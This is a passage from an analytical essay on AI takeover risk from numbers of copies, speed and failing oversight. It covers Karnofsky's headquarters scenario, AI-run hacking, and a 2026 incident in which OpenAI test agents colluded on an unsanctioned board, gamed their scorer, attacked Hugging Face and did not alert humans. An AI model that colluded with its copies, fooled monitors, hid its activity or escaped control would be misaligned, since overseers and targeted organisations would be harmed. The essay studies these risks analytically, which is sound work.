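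Amodei counts the copies that run at the same moment, while Karnofsky's formula counts the copies that could run for a year. If a company uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, its computers do about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If each copy needs 10¹³ operations a second, those computers could run about 6 million copies at once. At 50 tokens a second, each copy would write more than ten times as fast as a person speaks. Amodei's figures are therefore plausible for hardware that already exists, although a model that writes quickly may still need many more words than a person to solve a problem.

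The inhabitants of Amodei's country also outdo Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, so his example combines the scale argument with the ability argument. Without their genius and speed, the country would be much less alarming. South Korea has about 50 million people, many of them highly educated, and nobody expects it to conquer the world. Karnofsky's systems are only human-level, so he needs a larger population, comparable to that of all humanity. If the first human-level system starts with 160,000 copies, his argument depends on that number growing.

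### From a population to a takeover

Growing from 160,000 copies to 300 million would take about 11 doublings. The copies could earn money by trading shares or writing software, but someone would still have to make the chips and supply the electricity. Karnofsky expects people to do most of this work, because running AI is profitable. In his main scenario, AI systems spread through the economy and perhaps operate robots, drones and aircraft. They mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity, much as people who want a revolution usually avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail.

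Most of the AI systems run in a few places that people could attack or disconnect, so Karnofsky thinks they would need at least one "AI headquarters", where they could safely run servers and factories. They might pay, deceive or threaten people into renting property for them, so that humans officially owned it. They might also hide what they were doing on a company's own servers by faking signs of ordinary work. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries now.

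Keeping the number of copies low would not necessarily help. If only a few human-level systems were running while the world was full of ordinary computers, one that escaped could rent or steal computing power and start to multiply with little competition. Karnofsky describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere", an image he borrows from the researcher Carl Shulman.

Everything in this account is within human ability. Criminals already use front companies, and guerrilla armies hide among civilians. But no such group has taken over the world, and *How dangerous is human-level AI?*, another forum post, discusses why. Some of the reasons would not apply to AI. People get tired and die, and they can't make backups of themselves. Other reasons would apply, such as the risk of detection and rivals who are just as clever and have already taken the easy opportunities.

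A commenter on that post imagines a thousand obstacles, each with a 1% chance of stopping an attempt. A single attempt would then have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of success, but a thousand independent attempts would have about a 4% chance of at least one success. More copies could therefore add to the danger even if they never cooperated. The attempts would not be independent, though, because people would strengthen their defences after the first failures.

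### Whether copies add up

Karnofsky compares the number of AI copies with the number of human workers, which makes sense only if the work of many copies adds up about as well as the work of many people.

Experiments with teams of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, suggest that extra copies help less and less on a single task. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, Anthropic found the biggest improvement between one agent and ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. OpenAI used 10,000 agents for its result on the Navier-Stokes equations. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than 10% of the credit to the use of many agents and said that 1,000 might have done nearly as well.

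Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, describes this loss with a number economists call λ. In their models, n workers on one task achieve as much as n^λ workers would if they never got in each other's way. Ord estimates λ at between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On that estimate, a million copies working on one problem would achieve between 1,000 and 16,000 times as much as one.

This loss weakens Karnofsky's argument less than it might seem to. Ord's range is close to the estimates for human teams, so people working on the same problem would lose about as much. The loss also applies only to workers who share a task, so a million copies each running a separate fraud would hardly interfere with each other.

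Copies tend to make the same mistakes, a weakness that human teams mostly avoid. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence, and allows for cases in which that number has a fixed upper limit. Such a limit can be low. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.2, a standard statistical formula shows that averaging the opinions of a million copies is no more reliable than averaging five independent ones.

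Other results conflict. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a team only matched a single agent despite using two to three times as much computing. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), several small teams working separately beat both one big team and the same number of agents working alone, and their advantage over the lone agents grew with the budget. That experiment included few runs with large teams and relied on a way to pick out the best team's answer. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites a comparison of 260 set-ups in which the benefit of coordination shrank as the individual agents got better. But Understanding AI describes a study by Microsoft and Berkeley researchers in which a team completed a task that a single agent never finished, even with plenty of time.

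These studies are too small and varied to settle how a million copies would perform. They suggest, though, that extra copies help most when a person or program can easily recognise a success. Hacking is an example, because one copy that finds a way in can tell all the others.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of copies did this. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, perhaps 30% to 40% of which are impossible to solve as instructed. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers were copies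 of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The agents were trying to get a passing score on their tasks. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt's summary, they had a general method of producing the answers without solving the problems. But they expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and reject such answers. After that, they mostly tried to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

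The agents benefited from their numbers. When one agent found an opening, hundreds of others took it up within hours, and over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined in. A coordinating agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. The agent that had started the board gave its notes to a copy with the same task and much more time left.

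The most interesting advantage is that a group can learn from experiments that end an agent's run. Some agents agreed to crash or finish their own runs so that others could see what happened. A single agent can't learn this way, however long it might otherwise have run. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

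Despite their numbers, about 1,200 agents made the same mistake and spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. OpenAI was not using a scorer that read the records, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks. Their coordination was also uneven. In one case, an agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied.

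The large number of agents did not give them a motive either, but the scale argument needs only systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, wherever those aims come from. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* argues that the agents had no goals of their own and broke the rules only to complete a task that people had assigned. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, similarly criticises Dwarkesh Patel for describing the agents as a civilisation, which in her view distracts from OpenAI's failures. Both may be right about the agents' inner lives, but the scale argument does not depend on them.

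Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford, went further in an interview with Yascha Mounk. He said people wrongly picture a thousand recruited hackers, when OpenAI had started one program and had it work on a thousand problems in parallel. He called the talk of forbidden collaboration ridiculous and blamed a badly designed and poorly run test, adding that OpenAI could have run the problems one at a time.

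Kaplan is right that a thousand copies are not a thousand independent minds, as their shared mistake shows. This is no objection to Karnofsky's argument, which is about copies of one program. OpenAI could have run the test one problem at a time, but then the agents could not have divided up the work or watched each other's experiments. Deciding who is to blame for the test also does little to establish what the copies could do once they were in contact.

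One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, gives the personal view that the incident is a major warning shot and possibly the last. The evidence is limited because the investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. They warn that these agents may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was.

### Whether copies would work together

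Copies of one model might cooperate unusually well. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* makes this point about software copies of a human, which would all have the same values. A commenter on *How dangerous is human-level AI?* adds that anyone who builds an army must stop the soldiers from stealing, defecting or overthrowing their leader, problems that an army of loyal copies would not have.

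However, agents with the same values can have different goals. Two copies of a selfish man would both want to live in his house. Each agent in the Hugging Face attack had its own score, and some hesitated to sacrifice it. One promised to take part in an experiment that would ruin its chances, then tried to delay it by two hours, until another agent pressed it to keep its promise. Still, Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents free-riding on others' work, and many agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks.

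This generosity may have come from training. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and encourages them to achieve goals together. Developers could presumably train models to cooperate less, but they have a commercial reason not to, because customers will pay for agents that work well as a team.

A conspiracy of millions also has to stay secret. If each of a million copies had an independent one-in-a-million chance of revealing the plan, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. But the chances might not be independent, because if copies are alike, they may all stay silent for the same reason. In the Hugging Face attack, many agents recognised that their actions were out of bounds. In about 1,300 records, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some said they had no way to report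 it, so an easy reporting channel might be a useful and cheap precaution.

Systems with different owners would find it harder to trust each other. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's essay argues that almost anything that helps AI systems coordinate also helps people watch them. For example, if the systems planned a revolt by email, an investigator could pretend to be an AI and ask about the plans. The agents on the message board had a version of this problem when one of them accidentally impersonated another. Some then began to sign their messages cryptographically, which proves who wrote a message but not that the writer is loyal.

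Karnofsky replied to such doubts that his essay covers only what would happen if AI systems did unite. He added that he would be extremely nervous if the main protection against catastrophe were that hostile systems had failed to agree. His worry seems fair, but it does not show that the systems would agree.

### Rival systems

Many people expect a balance of power to protect them. If many companies and governments have AI, no single system should be able to defeat the rest. Karnofsky accepts this as an answer to many frightening stories about new weapons. He thinks it fails if AI systems collectively want something different from what people want, because then only the total strength on each side matters.

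Amodei argues that many systems might go wrong together because companies train their models with similar methods, and most systems in use may derive from a handful of expensive ones. If ten companies' systems each had an independent 10% chance of being misaligned, all ten would be misaligned in one case in ten billion. If all ten companies used the same method, and it failed 10% of the time, all ten would be misaligned in one case in ten. Amodei also notes that a few misaligned systems could do great damage with weapons that are easier to use than to defend against.

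The balance therefore protects people only if enough of the systems are reliably on their side, and if those systems act when others misbehave. The Hugging Face attack offers mixed evidence on whether systems do this. One agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher for access to a dataset. Another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first dropped it. So copies can restrain each other, but in this case they blocked an email and continued the attack.

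Systems from different companies, trained in different ways, would be less likely than similar systems to share a fault or cooperate with each other. A government that wanted a balance of power might therefore care more about how many distinct kinds of AI system there were than about the total number.

### Switching off the servers

People can disconnect a server, and deleting a program is easier than killing a person. Karnofsky admits that this would put hostile systems at a disadvantage, but he claims that a large population of them would probably find some way to secure itself before anyone shut it down.

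The Hugging Face attack ended without a struggle over shutting the agents down. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think that some external process unexpectedly ended these agents' runs. Activity on the board then fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The agents had nothing like the headquarters Karnofsky describes, and hundreds of copies running on somebody else's servers are evidently very easy to stop.

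Stopping the copies did not remove the tendency to misbehave, because every new copy starts out with it. OpenAI had already erased an earlier message board on 6 July. Two days later, a new set of agents began to build another. People can stop the agents each time they notice them misbehaving, but they have to change the model to end the problem.

Hostile systems would also need people for longer than Karnofsky's comparison of numbers suggests. Another commenter on LessWrong notes that defeating humanity would be pointless if the power stations then failed. The systems would need robots that could run the power stations, mine materials and build more robots. This commenter guesses that the minimum would be many thousands of humanoid robots, and that a million would probably be enough. A second commenter replies that the systems could keep going with existing chips and scrap metal for decades.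 Somebody would still have to build the first robots.

This is a serious obstacle to a quick takeover by systems of ordinary ability, but it becomes less serious as people build large numbers of robots for their own purposes and connect them to AI.

### Companies and superintelligence

Some critics say the scale argument still depends on superintelligence. A commenter on *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* objects that a system equal to all of humanity, but perfectly coordinated, is "literally a superintelligence".

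Whether that is true depends on the number of copies. A million copies working at human speed would be about as large as a few of the biggest companies, so they would fall short of Bostrom's standard for collective superintelligence. Three hundred million fast copies that cooperated well might meet it. But whether we call the copies a collective superintelligence makes little difference to how dangerous they would be.

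The comparison with companies can also be reassuring. A large company is a group of human-level minds that can do far more than any individual, and it may pursue profit at other people's expense. People have lived with such groups for centuries and have taxed them, regulated them and sometimes broken them up. This history fits Barnett and colleagues' point about Microsoft.

One reason to reject the comparison is that companies grow slowly. Microsoft can't copy its best engineer 100,000 times, and it has to persuade each new employee to join. Its staff also quarrel, leave for better salaries and keep secrets from each other.

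A more important difference is that companies depend on people. A commenter on *How dangerous is human-level AI?* observes that human power comes almost entirely from other humans, and that AI would let someone hold power without them. If a company's directors decided to poison a city, they would need chemists, drivers and accountants, most of whom would refuse or call the police. The directors could also go to prison. A company staffed by copies of one misaligned system would have no human employees to refuse or report the plan, and it isn't clear what a court could threaten it with.

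## The argument from speed

Courts, police and engineers mostly act after something has started to go wrong, so they can protect only what is left when they arrive. A fast enough system may leave nothing to protect. Wiener gave this warning in 1960, and it doesn't depend on the machine being clever or having copies.

### Harm done before anyone responds

Let r be the rate at which a system does harmful work, as a multiple of one person's rate. Suppose people need t₁ hours to detect the problem, t₂ hours to decide what to do and t₃ hours to do it. The harm done before the first response is then

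H = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃).

For example, a company might take two hours to notice an intruder in its network, three hours to agree on a response and one hour to disconnect the right machines. A human intruder would get six hours of work done in that time. A system working at 100 times a person's pace would do 600 person-hours, or about 15 weeks of full-time work. A thousand copies would do about 300 years' worth.

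The human intruder and the fast system have the same skills and take the same steps. If doing something irreversible takes 500 person-hours, the company can stop the human with weeks to spare, but the fast system will finish an hour before the company acts.

The formula applies only when the rate of harm is constant. If the system copies itself and the number of copies doubles every hour, responding in five hours instead of six would prevent about half of the harm, compared with a sixth at a constant rate.

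### The Flash Crash

Programs with no general intelligence have already moved too fast for the people in charge of them. In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

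At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini tracks an index of 500 large US companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program took 20 minutes to sell the contracts, whereas the company had needed more than five hours to sell the same number in an earlier sale handled partly by people.

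The 9% rule produced a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, bought many of the contracts and then tried to sell them. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, passing them back and forth, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. This trading raised the volume, so the company's program sold faster, although there were few real buyers. The price of an E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

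No program had to malfunction or turn hostile to cause the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko and Kyle examined records of individual transactions and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell.

An automatic circuit breaker stopped the fall by pausing E-Mini trading on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. Selling pressure partly eased, buyers came back, and prices steadied when trading resumed. The pause worked even though five seconds was too short for anyone to work out what was happening. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. According to SIFMA (2020), a US securities industry association, the SEC later added limits that block trades in a stock outside a set price band.

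### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in a software update. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains that a technician had not copied the new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server no longer counted the shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders when it should have stopped. Knight had no working automatic safeguard to stop it. In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second, and Knight lost about $10 million a minute. A clerk making the same mistake by hand, at one trade a minute, would have made 45 unwanted trades in that time.

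Knight could have found the fault before any harm was done. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, its computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed the emails as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff soon saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked it to any control that could stop the orders.

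So Knight's technicians spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. The firm had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, and they looked for the cause while the system kept trading. During the search, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code there too. People who notice a problem at once may still need most of an hour to understand it, and acting before then may make it worse.

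### Stopping and undoing

Both events did limited damage. The exchanges could pause trading and cancel the worst trades. Knight had to bear its loss, but it could end the trading by disconnecting its system, and other people lost much less. To cause a catastrophe, a fast system would have to do something that people could neither stop part-way nor undo afterwards. The answers in this table are rough judgements:

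| Harm | Can people stop it once it has begun? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken share trades | Yes, by closing the market | Mostly |
| Theft of secret files | Only for files not yet copied | No |
| Sabotage of a power grid's controls | Often, by running the grid by hand | Mostly, but not any deaths |
| Launch of nuclear missiles | Hardly at all | No |
| Release of a contagious engineered virus | Slowly, with quarantine and vaccines | No |

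The missiles and the virus have neither protection. Theft is rarely a catastrophe in itself, but it could lead to one if the stolen file contains a misaligned AI system or the design of a weapon. Once a copy of the AI system is running on someone else's computers, the developer can no longer stop it by shutting down the developer's own computers.

People may also be unable to undo many small harms at once. A country with 50 repair crews, each able to restore one power station a day, will recover from a single act of sabotage in a day. If a fast system sabotages 5,000 small stations in one night, repairs will take 100 days, and people may die in the meantime because hospitals and water pumps have no power.

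### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

The programs in these financial cases could only trade, but AI systems can now do skilled work in many fields faster than any person can. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

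In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. In a shorter account, Anthropic puts the number of important human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign and says that Claude made thousands of requests at the peak, often several a second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later.

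Anthropic took ten days to work out the full extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them. In that time, even at human speed, one copy of Claude working nonstop could do six weeks of a person's full-time work, and the hackers were running several copies at once.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as login details that did not work, so the hackers had to check its claims.

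Outside experts doubted much of this account. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes security researcher Daniel Card calling it a marketing stunt. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports the complaint that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces other defenders could use to look for the same intruders. This is a serious weakness, because outsiders cannot check the 80% to 90% figure, and Anthropic benefits commercially if its models look capable.

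Another objection is that the hackers did nothing new. They mostly used common tools that anyone can download, and the researcher Kevin Beaumont said in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* that they "aren't inventing something new". This is a good reply to the claim that Claude had abilities people lack, but it does not weaken the argument from speed, which concerns familiar attacks carried out faster. The same article reports a more relevant doubt, that AI agents could not yet complete tasks with many steps without human help.

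### Simulated attacks on company networks

Tests in 2026 answered that doubt, at least for networks that nobody is defending. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

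An attacker who fails can try again, but a real company might be watching for another attack by then. AISI's network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

AISI has since built harder tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the protected part in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it could finish. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Again, no security team was responding. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a set-up mistake put the models further inside the network than intended.

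These results are better evidence of skill than of speed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably its fastest run. A team that noticed the intruder early and responded within six hours would have stopped a typical run well before the end. But many organisations have no such team, and GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra.

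Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. He still advises organisations to fix weaknesses "within hours, not days".

### What a fast system still has to wait for

Hacking is unusually well suited to a fast system because nearly all of the work happens on computers. Other tasks include steps that no amount of fast thinking can shorten. Suppose a system can speed up a share p of a task by a factor s, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole task then goes faster by a factor of

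1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Speeding up one part of a task saves limited time because the other parts take as long as before. Computer designers call this Amdahl's law. For example, a task might take a person 1,000 hours, with 900 spent thinking and writing and 100 spent waiting for a laboratory. A system that thinks and writes 100 times as fast would need 9 hours for the first part and still need 100 for the second. It would finish in 109 hours, about 9 times as fast as the person.

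| Share of the task that speeds up | Overall gain if that share goes 100 times faster | Overall gain if that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 1,000 |

GTG-1002 faced the same limit whenever Claude had to wait for a person to approve the next stage. Misaligned systems would not need anyone's approval, but they would still have to wait for physical processes and other people.

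Stealing files, committing online fraud and shutting down machines that are already on a network are almost entirely computation, while making a new virus or building a robot army also takes physical work. Persuasion is somewhere in between. A system can talk to a million people at once, but each of them still needs time to listen and think, and may want to ask a friend before doing anything drastic.

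At an overall gain of 9, a system would do about 55 person-hours of work during a six-hour response, instead of 600. But this is an average over the whole task, and the order of the steps matters. If the system completes the slow steps before anyone suspects it, the final six hours may include only fast ones, in which case it would do 600 person-hours of work. Slow steps protect people only if people notice them and recognise their purpose. A few orders of laboratory supplies may be easy to miss, though an unexplained factory is hard to hide.

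Most harms that a system could complete at full speed are therefore ones that people can stop or repair, while most irreversible harms involve slow physical work. The dangerous exceptions arise when people have already done that work and connected the result to a computer. Nuclear missiles, for example, take years to build but can be launched in minutes. If a government lets an AI system control the launch, as in Wiener's example of push-button war, speed alone could be enough for a catastrophe. The argument from speed therefore depends more on what people allow AI to control than on how fast it becomes.

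### Automated defence

People can reduce the harm by slowing the systems down or by responding sooner. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes legal limits on the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI, partly to keep it from running too fast. If a limit cut a system's speed from 100 times a person's to 10, the system would do 60 person-hours of work in six hours instead of 600. But a limit helps only if it also binds the people who would misuse AI, and a government that fears its rivals may not want to slow its own systems. Aguirre thinks enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips that AI uses.

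Responding sooner means using machines for defence. The consultancy Booz Allen calls for "machine-speed" defence in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), though it has an interest in the matter, since it does security work for the US government. If an automatic defence cuts off an AI intruder within ten seconds, and the intruder works at 100 times a person's pace, it will have done less than 17 minutes' worth of human work. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses before an attack, and to study attacks, as Anthropic did when it used Claude to analyse the data from its investigation of GTG-1002.

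The difficulty is false alarms. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a monitoring program checks a million actions a day, ten of which belong to a real attack. It catches all ten but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless actions. The company then gets about 1,010 alarms a day, 99% of them false. If a person spends ten minutes on each, reviewing them takes about 170 hours of work a day, and the real attack may wait in the queue for hours. If the program instead disconnects machines at every alarm, it will needlessly interrupt the company's work about a thousand times a day.

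Automatic defences can also make an emergency worse. During the Flash Crash, many firms had set their trading programs to pause after a sharp price move so that people could assess the situation. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but it removed many buyers at the same time. With hardly any traders left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but they could follow only some of their usual shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

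Whether automated defence takes the decision away from people depends on what they allow it to do. The exchange's circuit breaker followed a simple rule that people had chosen in advance, and it could only pause trading for a few seconds. People still made the decision, but earlier and with more time to think. If an AI system instead judges what counts as an attack and chooses how to respond, people can review its decisions only afterwards. If the defender is also a copy of the attacking model, it may have the same faults and fail to detect anything wrong.

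The greatest danger would come from automatic retaliation. A false alarm that launches missiles could start a war, and the counter-attack may force the other side to respond just as fast. Automatically pausing a market is safer because a false alarm interrupts trading for only a few seconds, and the pause gives people time to find out what has happened.

Even a pause is safe only for systems that can stop without hurting anyone. A stock exchange can safely close for an hour, unlike a hospital or a power grid. An attacker might be able to shut down a hospital by triggering its automatic defence, without breaking into its most important machines.

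## The argument from inscrutability and failing oversight

A pause or an automatic defence is useful only if somebody knows when to use it. Wiener's factory owner learned too late that he should stop making bottles. *Inscrutability* means that people cannot work out what a system is doing, or why, in the time they have. It would put the people who oversee AI in the same position as the factory owner.

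### Three ways oversight fails

People may be unable to understand the computation inside an AI system. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers set during training, and produces the next word. Engineers can print out all of these numbers, but they can't tell from the printout why the model produced that word. This problem already existed with models that could barely write a coherent paragraph, so it doesn't require an intelligent system.

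Oversight can also fail when each output is easy to read but there are too many to review. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person who read one a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 29 weeks to read them all, and the attack was over within days.

A single output can also be too hard for some people to judge. A patient usually can't evaluate a surgeon's plan, but another surgeon can. Similarly, a human-level system could propose a new design for a city's water supply that the mayor can't assess. Engineers could, but they might need six months, and the mayor might have to decide within a week.

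None of these cases requires more than human ability, so all of them can support the scale argument. Only the ability argument depends on outputs that no expert could judge even with ample time.

### Why numbers and speed are not enough

Scale and speed aren't dangerous in themselves. If a company employed a million fast AI clerks but could see every harmful act coming and forbid it, the clerks would threaten nobody. Poor oversight can be dangerous even without scale or speed. An embezzler who works alone at human speed can steal for ten years if nobody reads the accounts.

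Suppose a plan requires k harmful actions. People review a share c of all actions, and a reviewer who looks at a harmful one recognises it with probability q. If the reviews are independent of each other, the chance that the whole plan escapes notice is

(1 − c × q)ᵏ.

A large volume of work lowers c, and work that is hard to judge lowers q. Being able to read a system's internal computation would raise q, because a reviewer could then see the purpose of an action that looks harmless.

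If people review half of all actions and recognise half of the harmful ones they see, a plan with ten harmful actions has about a 6% chance of escaping notice. If the volume of work grows tenfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, the chance rises to about 78%. Reviewing every action won't help if reviewers can't recognise any of the harmful ones.

The formula is also somewhat reassuring about large conspiracies. Even with the larger volume of work, a plan with 200 harmful actions would escape notice less than 1% of the time. The kind of takeover Karnofsky describes, with front companies, hidden servers and weapons, should therefore be easier to detect than a single act of sabotage. But people would still have to recognise what they saw and be able to stop it.

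### Finding and checking

One great advantage for overseers is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku puzzle, which can take a long time to solve but which anyone can check quickly. Some tasks are about as hard to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. Others are harder to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

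A formal proof of, say, the Riemann Hypothesis is an extreme example of something easy to check. A program can confirm the proof even if people don't understand it or the system that helped find it.

No program can do this for a business plan. As Barak and Edelman pointed out, a company has to try a plan before anyone can judge it with confidence.

A large code base falls somewhere in between. Wei notes that a team of engineers might need years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. Using the site shows that the code does what it should, but not that it never does anything else, because even a million tests leave other inputs untested. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program is safe, but they first have to define "safe" precisely, which can be as much work as writing the program.

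Wei also notes that preparation can make checking easier. Reading a stranger's code is tedious, but a good set of tests, once written, can check each new attempt in seconds.

Researchers disagree about how far this advantage extends. In the online essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the writer guesses that most of his differences with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano come from Christiano's belief that verifying solutions is generally easy. Yudkowsky takes nearly the opposite view in *AGI Ruin*. He argues that nobody can judge the effects of an AI's outputs by inspecting the outputs, because the effects occur in a vast world that people understand poorly. He adds that no output people could check would be powerful enough to save the world.

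Yudkowsky's last claim seems too strong. A trial can show that a vaccine works even if nobody understands its design, and a vaccine against a deadly pandemic would be very powerful. He also writes, in the copy of his essay on MIRI's website, that he considers none of the difficulties he lists impossible for human science, given 100 years and unlimited retries. Much of his objection is therefore about how little time people have, which is also a concern in the scale argument.

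A better reason for doubt is that checking becomes harder when the person or system being checked wants to deceive. A reviewer might catch 99% of the mistakes an honest engineer makes at random. That record doesn't show how often she would catch a deliberate flaw, because a dishonest engineer chooses where to put it.

Wei also concludes from these differences that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls this the verifier's law. If he is right, AI will become most superhuman at tasks whose results people can easily check, which would weaken the ability argument a little. But a task can be easy to verify and still be dangerous, as breaking into a computer is.

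### A company that doubled its output

Some of the best evidence about volume comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer each month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product.

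| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share labelled as written by AI | near zero | about 90% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times the earlier level. The company's total rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% before the target to 32% by the end. Because the total had also grown, the number of changes that no colleague had reviewed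 rose roughly ninefold.

None of this showed up in the usual measures of quality. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly.

Flat rates could mean that the code was as good as before, or that people were no longer finding its flaws. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 10% of changes have a flaw and reviewers catch half of them, so 5% of changes enter the product with a flaw. Staff later notice and undo two-fifths of those, which makes the revert rate 2% and leaves another 3% of changes with flaws that nobody has found.

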